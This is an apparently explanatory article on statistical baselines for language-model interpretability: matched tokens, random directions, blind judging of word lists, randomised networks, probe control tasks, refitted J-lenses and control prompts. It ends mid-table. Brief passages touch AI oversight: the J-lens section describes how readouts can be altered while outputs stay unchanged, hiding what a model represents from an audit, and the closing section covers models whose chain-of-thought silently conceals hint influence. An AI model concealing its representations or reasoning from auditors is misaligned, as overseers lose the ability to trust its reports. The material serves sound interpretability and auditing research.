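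A test that allows for correlation can miss true effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a simpler test had found both true and false gene sets. The false ones came from differences in gene length, a nuisance property much like vector length. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven datasets but also missed the true one in two. It is therefore better to match on vector length directly than to rely on the correction to remove its effects.

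### Word categories in Pythia's unembedding matrix

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used matched tokens to study when the rows of W_U acquire meaning during training. For each of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, they trained a probe to separate the category's rows from all the others. They repeated this at 32 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of Pythia-160M. The experiment uses no activations, but it has a similar problem because a probe might recognise animal words by their frequency or row length.

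They compared the probes with three controls:

- A metadata-only probe, which used each token's frequency, character length, row length, leading space and general type, but not the row itself.
- Matched random tokens, which replaced the category with tokens from the same bins.
- A within-bin shuffle, which reassigned the category labels among tokens in the same bin.

The median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end, where guessing gives 0.5. The metadata-only probe predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 of 143,000 its median accuracy was lower than that of the probes on the rows. By the same step, 33 of the 35 categories had scored above the 95th percentile of both the random tokens and the shuffle, and all 35 had by step 1,000.

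Drawing random tokens and shuffling labels are nearly the same null, since each produces a random set of tokens with the category's mix of properties. Agreement between them therefore adds little evidence. They differ mainly in sparse bins. If a bin contains only one token, a shuffle can't move its label, so that token keeps its original label in every surrogate. The random draws relax the match when a bin is empty.

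He and colleagues made only 20 surrogates of each kind per category, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, and a category could pass a 5% test only by beating all 20. If no category had real structure, about 1.7 of the 35 would pass by chance against a given null, so the 33 that passed are strong evidence for the categories as a group. But no single category could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 35 tests, which would require at least 699 surrogates.

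The original comparison also favoured the real categories. In 37% of cases, a category token used to test the probe had a variant in the training data, such as *Dog* for *dog*. Random tokens would rarely have such variants. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word in either the training or the test data, the final median accuracy fell to 0.841, and one category, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, stayed at chance throughout. They didn't rerun the nulls, but the original ones should still be roughly right because the change would affect few random tokens. From step 1,000 onwards, 34 of the 35 categories scored above those nulls.

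These nulls didn't match the words on similarity, which was correct because the claim being tested was that words in a category have similar rows. Surrogates with equally similar rows would have removed the effect. When the claim is about an activation, the null should match the words on similarity, because that similarity is not the effect being tested.

### When a reader names the theme

Researchers often have no list in advance. They read the top words and then name a theme, which gives them far more chances to find something. Suppose a theme counts as present when at least four of 30 words fit it. If the theme covers 1% of the vocabulary, about one random list in 4,500 will qualify. But a reader who could recognise 1,000 such themes would find at least one in roughly a fifth of random lists. Broad themes appear by chance even more often. If a fifth of the vocabulary were names, 88% of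 random lists would contain at least four.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used this four-in-30 rule in an early test with a random baseline, reported in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They studied value vectors, fixed vectors that a model adds to the residual stream in amounts that depend on the input. Graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of value vectors from GPT-2 and an older model, WikiLM. They did the same for 10 random vectors whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation as those of the value vectors.

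| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

The type of pattern better distinguished the value vectors from the random vectors. In WikiLM, the random vectors' patterns all consisted of names, which make up much of the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the value vectors' top tokens fitted a semantic pattern, compared with 4% for the random vectors.

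However, the baseline had only 10 random vectors, so each list accounts for 10 percentage points, and two or three lists could have produced most of the 16%. The vectors also didn't match the covariance of the real ones, and the study doesn't mention any blinding in the annotation.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, rather than in words. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random or came from the top of a ranking. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets.

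The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely had them, but they weren't evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the top sentences in any ranking tend to come from a few clusters. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, but began with dates in text from Wikipedia.

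Random directions gave far fewer themes than real vectors in one study and just as many in the other, so a researcher has to measure how often random directions give themes for the model and type of list being studied.

#### A hand count without a baseline

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices. They found that the training had in effect added one fixed vector to the activations. They applied the logit lens to such vectors from layers 20 to 29, counted by hand how many of the top ten tokens related to risk or safety, and concluded that the vectors were interpretable at many layers. The share of related tokens tended to be higher at layers where training had worked better, which is some evidence that the counts reflect more than luck.

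But they don't describe a random baseline or blinding, and their example for the safety vector at layer 22 shows how much the count depends on who is counting. The ten tokens include *cautious* and *cautions*, six words in several languages meaning roughly *reduce* or *less*, a Hindi word for *if* or *when*, and *clarinet*. A strict counter would score this list two out of ten, and a generous one would score it eight. The six words for reduction are also near-translations of each other, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent matches.

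The study already had the lists needed for a better test, in which someone would count both risk words and safety words in every list without knowing which vector it came from.

#### Measures that need no judge

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, evaluated vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B in two ways. Reading the top five tokens by eye gave mixed results. The list for *guilty* began with *guilt*, but the other four tokens had no obvious connection to guilt. Hollowell also measured the rank of each emotion's own word among all 256,000 tokens, which requires no judgement. The median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23.

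A rank of 23,700 is within the top 10% of the vocabulary, and a random shuffle would give a median near 128,000, yet Hollowell calls such ranks "unreadable". Most emotion words are ordinary English words in a vocabulary full of fragments and other languages, so matched words might rank just as high. Word frequency explained at most about 7% of the variation in the layer at which emotions became readable, but this doesn't show whether emotion words outrank similar words. For each emotion word, the other 170 would make a convenient null, although it would be hard for *afraid* to outrank near-synonyms such as *scared*.

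Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared a feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens with the tokens that activated it most strongly in text. For one feature in Gemma 2, 82% of the activating tokens were on the logit-lens list, whose top five were all forms of *primary*. But amplifying the feature barely changed the probability that the model would produce those tokens. Even a list with a clear theme may therefore describe what a feature responds to rather than its effect on the model's output. The two sets could also share common tokens by chance, and swapping the lists between features would show how often this happens.

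### Judging word lists blind

If a claim depends on someone recognising a theme, the judge can be part of the test. The researcher applies the same lens to the real activation and to surrogate activations, such as the covariance-matched ones in the previous section. All the lists have the same number of tokens and are cleaned of fragments by the same rule, since a judge might otherwise spot the real list by its tidiness. The researcher then removes all information about prompts and layers, and shuffles the lists.

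In the simplest task, a forced choice, the judge sees one real list among 19 surrogates and picks the list that best fits bereavement. If the real list is exchangeable with the others, the judge has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, however biased or imaginative the judge is. One correct choice therefore gives a p-value of 0.05. Over ten messages, each with new surrogates, four or more correct choices would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries.

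If there is no predicted theme, the judge instead names a theme for each list and marks the words that fit, or answers that the list has no theme. The same judges should see both real and surrogate lists, because people differ in how readily they find patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues' six annotators recorded between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

A language model can also act as the judge, and it can score far more surrogates than a person would. Each set of lists should go in a fresh conversation with no description of the experiment. The model, like a human judge, needs the option to answer "none", because it may be especially likely to supply a theme when asked for one.

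#### When the judge finds themes in both

Suppose the judge names a theme for 14 of 20 real lists and 11 of 20 surrogates. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of the real lists about 26% of the time, so the themes are poor evidence that the activations are special. The themes may still have two different causes. Adding lists of matched words drawn from the bins without using a direction can help separate those causes.

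| Themes in real lists | Themes in random-direction lists | Themes in random-word lists | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Rarely | The activations |
| Often | Often | Rarely | The geometry of the vocabulary |
| Often | Often | Often | The judge's standards |

If the judge's standards are too loose, the researcher can require more matching words or narrower themes and repeat the test with new lists. Stricter standards may not help if the geometry is responsible. In BERT, the patterns covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, so they were about equally strong.

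In that case, it is better to test whether the theme changes with the content of the messages. The judge receives ten lists and the ten messages they came from, in random order, and tries to match each list to its message. Themes that come only from geometry do not help with this, although words copied from the messages might. Another option is to treat the judge's theme as a hypothesis, write a new list of words for it, and run the matched-list test on activations from fresh messages.

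## Randomised models, control tasks and refitted lenses

Surrogate activations and word lists leave the model and the lens unchanged. Researchers can also replace the model to test whether a finding depends on anything the original model learned, or refit the lens to test whether the finding depends on how the lens was built.

### Randomising every weight

The simplest randomised-model baseline replaces every trained weight with a random number and repeats the analysis. If a method finds as much in the random network as in the trained one, its findings are not evidence of anything learned.

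*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few features. Researchers usually give a language model the passages that activate a feature most and ask it to describe what the feature means. They then score the description by how well it helps a language model identify which words activate the feature.

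The study trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of random counterpart. The first replaced each trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance. The second kept the trained embeddings and W_U and redrew the rest. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, the study gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so the input carried no information about which occurrences were the same word.

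In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, while descriptions for the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Random networks can score well because they still represent different words differently. One feature from a fully random version of Pythia-6.9b responded to the token *Stark*, whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The language model used to describe features described it as responding to people or entities with authority over something. That description is poor, but features that respond to only one or two tokens are generally easier to describe than others.

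Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but not in those of the random ones, a difference the usual score didn't reflect. The study doesn't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

The same check can help researchers choose a test statistic. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used an image model to compare several scores on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Some scores fell sharply without training, one barely changed, and another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

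### Randomising part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions appeared far more often than others.

All four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, one of the other designs, recovered three of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that generated the data.

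The true features of real activations are unknown, so the study compared trained autoencoders with three partly random ones. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. One baseline fixed the decoder at random values, and another did the same to the encoder. A third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder's directions move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

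The soft-frozen baseline did nearly as well as full training. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability with one design, against 0.90 for full training, and it explained 79% of the variance with another, against 85%. But the baseline is much less random than its name suggests, because training could still turn its features a long way towards particular directions. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to it. In the 2,304-dimensional activations of the model, Gemma 2 2B, the closest of the autoencoder's 73,728 features would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given direction by chance.

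The two strictly frozen baselines are better nulls, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained about 60% of the variance. On a test of whether changing features edits one fact without disturbing others, they scored roughly 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.72 or more for full training.

The partly random autoencoders came closest to the fully trained ones on sparse probing, which picks the features that best distinguish examples of a concept and measures how well they predict it. In one setting, the autoencoder with a random decoder and the fully trained one both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features will track a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. The study shows that several popular scores can be high when much of the autoencoder is random, but not that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones.

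### Comparing probes with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns weight randomisation into a formal test. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs. The test trains a probe on the real network and on each of many randomised copies. The p-value is the fraction of copies whose probes do at least as well as the real network's, after adding one to both the number of those copies and the total number of copies.

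An appendix applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Where a place is, Pythia-160m | Much better even at the embeddings | The last layers are better by about 25 standard deviations |

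The first result is compatible with BERT encoding sentiment. A random network preserves much of the information about which words a review contains, and words such as *awful* reveal a lot about its sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks also tended to grow in the later layers, but never reached significance.

For the third task, the study kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the gap was 25 standard deviations because the random networks' scores varied so little.

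*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends focusing on how much better a method scores on the trained network than on a randomised one. This difference is more useful than a p-value alone, which can only be used to reject the hypothesis that the trained network is another random one.

### Why a random model is a poor null for a lens

The scores that Heap and colleagues tested depend on which passages activate a feature, so whether the unembedding matrix W_U is meaningful doesn't affect them. But a lens's results depend heavily on W_U, because the lens uses it to decode every activation.

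In a random W_U, the row for *grief* is no closer to the row for *sympathy* than to the row for *carburettor*, so the lens returns a list of unrelated words for any activation. A trained model will beat this null whenever its lists contain related words, which can happen even when the vector being read has no content.

If the four grief words have rows of length 1 in the trained W_U and an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, their mean score over isotropic random directions has a standard deviation of 0.79. If the rows have the same length but are orthogonal, as they nearly are in a random W_U, the standard deviation is 0.5. About 15% of random directions read with the trained W_U would therefore exceed a 5% threshold taken from the random model, and the excess is due entirely to the similarity of the grief words' rows.

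A better null keeps the trained vocabulary, or at least some of its geometry, and removes something else. The possibilities answer different questions.

| Null | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reinitialise all the blocks | Trained embeddings and W_U | Do the trained layers add anything to the prompt's words and the vocabulary's geometry? |
| Reinitialise one block | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on this layer? |
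| Rotate the activations | W_U, the activations' lengths and the angles between them | Does it matter how the activations line up with the vocabulary? |
| Use an early checkpoint | The architecture and whatever the model had learned by then | Did the model learn this early or late? |

#### Reinitialised blocks

A block is the part of a layer that computes what to add to the residual stream. Researchers reinitialise a block by replacing its weights with random ones, preferably with the same mean and variance as the originals. Heap and colleagues found that networks made this way resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained Pythia did, probably because the weights kept their scale.

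A network with random blocks is a harder null for a probe to beat than for a lens. Information about "died" can reach the full stop after "March" only through random matrices, which scramble it. A probe trained on that network can learn to undo some of the scrambling, so it may still recognise messages that contain the word. A lens can't learn to do this because it uses the original W_U, so it outputs unrelated tokens.

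A lens that beats this null at the full stop may therefore still be picking up associations with "died". The message about a phone that died in March is a better test of that. The null is harder to beat at the token "died" itself, because the residual stream carries the word's embedding forward even when the blocks are random. This matters most in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

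The J-lens also needs refitting for each random network, since J describes what that network's later blocks do. Nineteen random networks require 19 fits, which may take a lot of compute for a large model.

#### Rotated activations

A random rotation turns all the activations at a layer in the same way before the lens reads them. Similar activations stay similar, but they no longer align with the words as before. For the logit lens without normalisation, this is the same as putting a random rotation where the J-lens has J.

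Randomly rotating a single activation gives the norm-matched isotropic null, which is easy to beat. Rotation is more useful when the test statistic depends on many activations, such as the difference in T between bereavement messages and others, because applying the same rotation to all of them preserves the angles and distances between them. The band rotations described earlier are a stricter version.

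Rotation is useless as a null for most linear probes, because retraining the probe after the rotation can adjust its weights to match and recover the original accuracy. A null for a probe therefore has to remove information, although a lens can fail just because the information is in an unfamiliar direction.

#### Early checkpoints

An early checkpoint can have a partly meaningful W_U but lack abilities the model learns later. In Pythia-160M, for example, the word categories in *Learning to Read Out* had emerged by step 1,000, so a researcher could apply a lens to a checkpoint from soon after that, using that checkpoint's own W_U.

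However, a single checkpoint gives only one value of T rather than a null distribution, and it may already contain part of the effect. Checkpoints are therefore better for showing when a result appears during training than for calculating a p-value. Most companies also don't release them.

### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, relying little on how the network organises its activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this.

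Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it wherever the word appears. *Letters* might always be labelled 7 and *store* always 2. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

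| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 68% | 27 points |
| Two-layer network | 96% | 91% | 5 points |

In this invented example, the larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 96% accuracy is weaker evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that choosing a probe by selectivity could change which layer of a model seemed to represent parts of speech best.

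A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so a flexible probe can memorise the labels. An ordinary shuffle would instead give *letters* a new random label each time it appeared. The probe could then learn nothing that helps with new sentences, so its accuracy would fall to chance however flexible it was.

#### Objections to selectivity

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers who want to estimate how much information an activation contains should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weaker probe gives a worse estimate. They also pointed out that an activation can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. This is a good objection to some claims about information, but researchers usually want to know whether the information is easy to extract, and then the probe's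 flexibility matters.

The same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, given the activations. Random labels take more effort to learn than real ones, even when a large probe eventually gets both right, so researchers can use this measure to distinguish them without needing a small probe.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. The control task is easiest where activations identify the current word most clearly, as they often do in early layers. Selectivity may then rise in later layers because the word is harder to identify, even if grammar is no easier to read.

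Control tasks also suit words better than whole messages. If a researcher gives each of 100 messages a random label, no probe can learn to predict the labels of new messages, so control accuracy will be about 50%. The labels need to follow some irrelevant property that recurs across messages. In the grief example, all messages about storing letters could get one label and all messages about storing photographs the other, with the label for each kind of object chosen at random.

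#### What to report now

For a probe, the better-supported practice is to report both its accuracy and its gain over the same probe on randomised networks, with a measure of uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends shuffled labels and controls that preserve the task as nulls. Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes of different sizes, but it doesn't show whether the trained blocks contributed anything, because words can also be distinguishable in a random network's activations.

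None of these baselines shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the information a probe relies on and checking whether the model's predictions change.

### Refitting the lens

The tuned lens and the J-lens depend on the text used to fit them. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by fitting two J-lenses to Qwen3.5-9B, one on 100 English prompts and the other on 100 Chinese prompts. It then applied both lenses to the same activations, taken from 80 other prompts.

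The lenses produced words in different scripts on 39 of the 80 prompts. For one Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens produced *London* and the Chinese lens produced the Chinese word for London. A researcher with only one of these lenses could have concluded from this activation that the model was thinking in that lens's language.

This affects Anthropic's evidence that English is the model's more natural internal language, since Gurnee and colleagues used a fitted lens to find English words while the model processed a Chinese prompt. Finding English words with a lens fitted on English text is weak evidence for their conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. Logit-lens studies avoid this particular problem because that lens isn't fitted to text.

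#### Features shared by different words

To test whether the two lenses were picking up the same thing in different languages, the study used a sparse autoencoder in an unusual way. It trained the autoencoder on the rows of W_U instead of on activations, so that each token's row became a sum of a few hundred shared directions. A token's score then splits into one contribution from each of these readout features, plus an error term and a constant. If w is the token's row, z_i the amount of feature i in that row, d_i the feature's direction and x the vector that the lens passes to W_U, then

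⟨w, x⟩ = constant + Σ_i z_i ⟨d_i, x⟩ + error.

The dominant feature is the one with the largest contribution, positive or negative. The two lenses had the same dominant feature in at least two of four chosen layers on 77 of the 80 prompts, so they must have agreed on at least 36 of the 39 prompts where the scripts differed. The study found no matches in 159 comparisons that substituted an unrelated token, or in 240 that paired the lenses across different prompts.

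The count overstates the agreement at any one layer, because it required a match in only two of the four layers. A revised version of the study replaces the count with a rate for each layer, ranging from 26% to 75% in Qwen and from 44% to 78% in a second model, Ministral.

The two nulls were also easy to beat, because the row for *London* is probably more similar to the row for its Chinese translation than to the row for an unrelated token. A harder test would compare *London* with the Chinese word for Paris, to distinguish agreement about the city from agreement that the answer is some European capital.

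The features also depend on the fit. When He and colleagues retrained the autoencoder on a smaller Qwen model with a different random seed, a typical feature had a cosine of only about 0.33 with its nearest counterpart. The groups of tokens behind the features were more stable, overlapping 13 to 15 times as much as those for unrelated comparisons. The autoencoder also depends partly on text, because its training gives extra weight to tokens that the model often predicts on English Wikipedia passages.

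#### How much disagreement is noise?

Two lenses can disagree because their corpora differ or because each corpus is a small sample. Refitting a lens on new samples from one language measures the effect of sampling. In the revised study, refitting changed the top token only 1–10% of the time, which suggests that the language of the corpus caused most of the disagreement.

Fitting the lenses on 300 prompts instead of 100 did little to reduce their disagreement. The English and Chinese lenses used different scripts on 33 prompts, down from 39, while the English and German lenses reported different top tokens on 76 of 90 prompts, up from 73. This also suggests that the disagreement is not mostly noise, since larger samples should then have reduced both counts substantially. However, the reported language changed on 11 of the English–Chinese prompts, so 100 prompts may be too few for claims about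 individual readouts.

For the grief example, the researcher could fit one J-lens on general web text and another on conversations, refit each on several samples, and compute T and its null distribution with every lens. The spread of T across lenses measures how much the result depends on the fit, but it is not a null distribution.

Using the same lens for the real activation and its surrogates protects against a general bias towards *sorry*, because the surrogates get the same boost, but it doesn't show what the activation represents. If the fitting corpus contains many apologies after bad news, the lens might read an activation that represents only bad news as *sorry*. A second lens fitted on news reports could reveal this.

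### When the readout changes but the outputs don't

The J-lens has another weakness that refitting on other text doesn't remove. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network's J-lens readouts can change while its outputs stay the same.

This is because J is an average of derivatives, which describe what would happen if an activation moved slightly in any direction. Real activations occupy only a thin region of the space, and many of those directions lead out of it. The outputs constrain how the network behaves inside the region, but not its slope in the directions that lead out. Similarly, you can know the height of the ground at every point along a path without knowing how steeply it slopes on either side.

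Mackey and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, two smooth functions can have the same values on every activation that occurs but different average derivatives. They demonstrate the effect in Llama 3.2 3B by changing the J-lens readout for a sentence while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged.

In the study, an attempt to fix the lens by keeping only the derivatives along the region where activations occur made it substantially worse at recovering known intermediate concepts in three open models. Much of the J-lens's success therefore depends on the part of J that the outputs don't determine.

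This doesn't make the readouts of ordinary models arbitrary. Mackey and colleagues think that training also shapes the network's behavior outside the region, which would explain why that part of J is so informative. The danger is greater when someone has a reason to hide what a model represents. Surrogate activations wouldn't expose the change, because the same altered lens would read them too.

The logit lens uses no derivatives, so this kind of change does not affect it. Linear probes are also unaffected. Either can serve as a second check when an audit depends on the J-lens. But the J-lens and the logit lens often disagree in ordinary models, especially in earlier layers, so a disagreement between them justifies investigation but does not prove tampering.

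## Control prompts and text-only baselines

Random directions and randomised networks are artificial, so they may not resemble real activations closely enough. Control prompts, which are real inputs that lack the claimed content, avoid this problem because their activations come from the trained model. Ideally a control prompt would differ from the original only in lacking that content, but prompts that differ in content usually differ in other ways too.

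### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ as little as possible apart from the claimed content. The earlier control, "My phone died in March", removes the word *grandmother* as well as the bereavement, and "My grandmother moved in March" removes *died*. A lens that only added up the associations of each word could therefore score the real message above both controls. "My grandmother's phone died in March" is a better control because it contains both words but describes no bereavement.

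The readout positions should also match. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" in Qwen's J-lens readouts of ambiguous sentences. These tokens appeared less when the researchers added clarifying text, which is what a minimal pair should show. But they also appeared more on punctuation than on other tokens, so comparing a full stop with an ordinary word would confuse the effect of ambiguity with that of punctuation.

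In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the question about storing letters can't affect the activation at the full stop after "March". A control that changed only that question would be uninformative because the readout would be identical.

One pair gives a difference in T but no null distribution. With n pairs, the researcher averages the n differences and compares that average with those produced by relabelling. If the content has no effect, the labels within a pair are interchangeable, and swapping them reverses the sign of that pair's difference. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of them whose average is at least as large as the observed one. The 2ⁿ assignments include the observed one, so the p-value needs no +1 correction.

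Four pairs can't give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.063. Nine pairs, one for each of Anthropic's bereavement prompts, can give one as low as 1/512. If eight of the nine differences were positive and the negative one was the smallest in size, only two of the 512 assignments, including the real one, would give a result at least as large, for a p-value of 0.004.

None of the control prompts should involve bereavement, but they should vary in every other way, because relabelling can't detect a flaw they all share, such as a phone in every message.

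### When the prompt merely mentions the concept

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how much the choice of control can matter. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on something unrelated, such as citrus fruits. In one example, *orange* was the J-lens's top word at a range of layers midway through "crookedly". Across many trials, they measured how often the target ranked first at any layer and position. When the models were not told to think about anything, the rate was approximately zero.

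The baseline used the same search over layers and positions, so it is good evidence that the copied sentence and the geometry of the vocabulary don't produce *orange* by themselves. But the baseline prompts didn't name the subject, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the word appearing in the prompt.

An appendix adds prompts that mention the target without asking the model to do anything with it. With these prompts, the target ranked first on most trials for fruits and similar categories, and for mental arithmetic. Telling the model to focus on the target raised the rate only modestly. Telling it not to think about the target produced about the same rate as mentioning it, while calling the target irrelevant lowered the rate well below that in every model.

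The near-zero baseline makes the instruction to focus look much more effective than it was. The gap between the prompt that mentions the target and the prompt that calls it irrelevant is better evidence that instructions affect the readout, because both prompts name the target.

Wording can also affect the results. Gurnee and colleagues used five to eight phrasings of each instruction. In a harder task, where Claude Opus 4.5 had to keep track of the number of characters in a line, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the phrasing. With only one phrasing per condition, an effect of wording could easily be mistaken for an effect of the instruction.

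Another example from the same paper uses a pair of prompts. Each lists past choices between A and B, says that the latest outcome made the model either happy or sad, and asks it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. At the final full stop, the lens gave words such as *repeat* and *continuation* in the happy version and *switch* and *change* in the sad one. Both versions name both strategies, so the presence of those words in the prompt can't explain the difference. Swapping the corresponding J-lens directions between the prompts also reversed the model's choice.

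The bereavement message never uses the word *grief*, which rules out the simplest kind of priming. However, *died* could still prime related words, so the control about the grandmother's phone is necessary.

### The same passage after a different question

Researchers can also keep the passage the same and change what comes before it. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before a passage. One asked for the next word, which required the model to use some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked the model to name that property. The researchers then counted the positions in the passage where the property's label was among the lens's top ten words.

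One passage led up to an adjective. Adjective-related words appeared at three positions when the model was asked about the next word's part of speech, but at none when it was asked for the next word itself, even though it still answered with an adjective. Five other passages, on tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, gave a similar pattern.

The passage's own words can't explain these differences, but the question might. Asking about parts of speech could bring up *adjective*, *noun* and *verb* whatever the passage contains. To check, a researcher could put both questions before a second passage that leads up to a noun. If s is the score for *adjective*, A is the adjective passage and B is the noun passage, the test statistic would be

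[s(name, A) − s(next, A)] − [s(name, B) − s(next, B)].

Anything that the naming question adds to *adjective* in both passages cancels out.

A larger experiment used 11 passages and three tasks. Number words were almost absent from the readout when the model only had to continue the text with lines of the same width. They appeared when it had to state the number of characters in a line, and most often when it had to give the first letter of that number. The answer in this last task was a letter, so the number words in the readout weren't just a preview of the output.

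When the researchers replaced the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed from F to S. Priming is a poor explanation for this change, although questions about numbers may still prime number words in general.

### Shuffling the positions

Position shuffling tests whether a readout persists from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the J-lens's top word at one position was also its top word a little later, and compared this rate with the rate after shuffling the positions. Persistence was near the shuffled level in early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell back towards that level in the last layers.

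Shuffling preserves how often each word ranks first and changes only the order. This matters because a lens that favours a few hub words will repeat them by chance. If a comma ranks first at 40% of positions and no other top word appears twice, two random positions agree about 16% of the time, so an observed rate of 20% would be only slightly above chance.

The shuffle doesn't account for persistence in the text. An article about whales mentions whales repeatedly, so a lens that produced only words associated with the current one could also beat the null. Results from the early layers can't rule this out, because J-lens readouts there are mostly noise. A fairer comparison would measure persistence in a readout built from the text alone, such as a list of words that commonly appear near the current one.

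Shuffling is also the wrong null for testing whether a readout tracks something else in the text, such as whether grief words score higher in sentences about the grandmother. Both series change gradually, and shuffling one removes that smoothness, which makes chance correlations look too small, as it does with brain maps. A better null shifts one series by a random number of tokens and wraps the end around to the beginning, like a one-dimensional spin test. A 30-token message allows only 29 shifts, which limits the p-value to 0.033 at best, so longer texts are preferable.

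### Moving labels between matched prompts

Some readouts are meant to predict what a model will do. In one common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and label each case by whether the hint influenced the answer. A readout may predict these labels by detecting the question's difficulty, since a model may rely more on hints for hard questions.

*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* describes a probe that predicted, before the model began reasoning, whether a hint would change the model's answer. Its AUC was 0.849, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Every prompt contained a hint, so the probe could not have relied on detecting whether one was present, but it may have been detecting the question's difficulty.

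The proposed check is to remove the hints, keep the labels from the hinted versions, and train a new probe on the resulting activations. If the new probe predicts the labels about as well as the original, the original result probably came from the questions. Retraining is essential because the original probe might fail on prompts without hints simply because they differ from its training data. A lens score with a fixed word list needs no retraining.

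Nanda expected many false positives from the J-lens, and a commenter on Nanda's review responded by running a similar check on it. The commenter preregistered the evaluation and used a publicly released J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B, along with a version of the model known to follow hints silently. The scores appear to be AUCs.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
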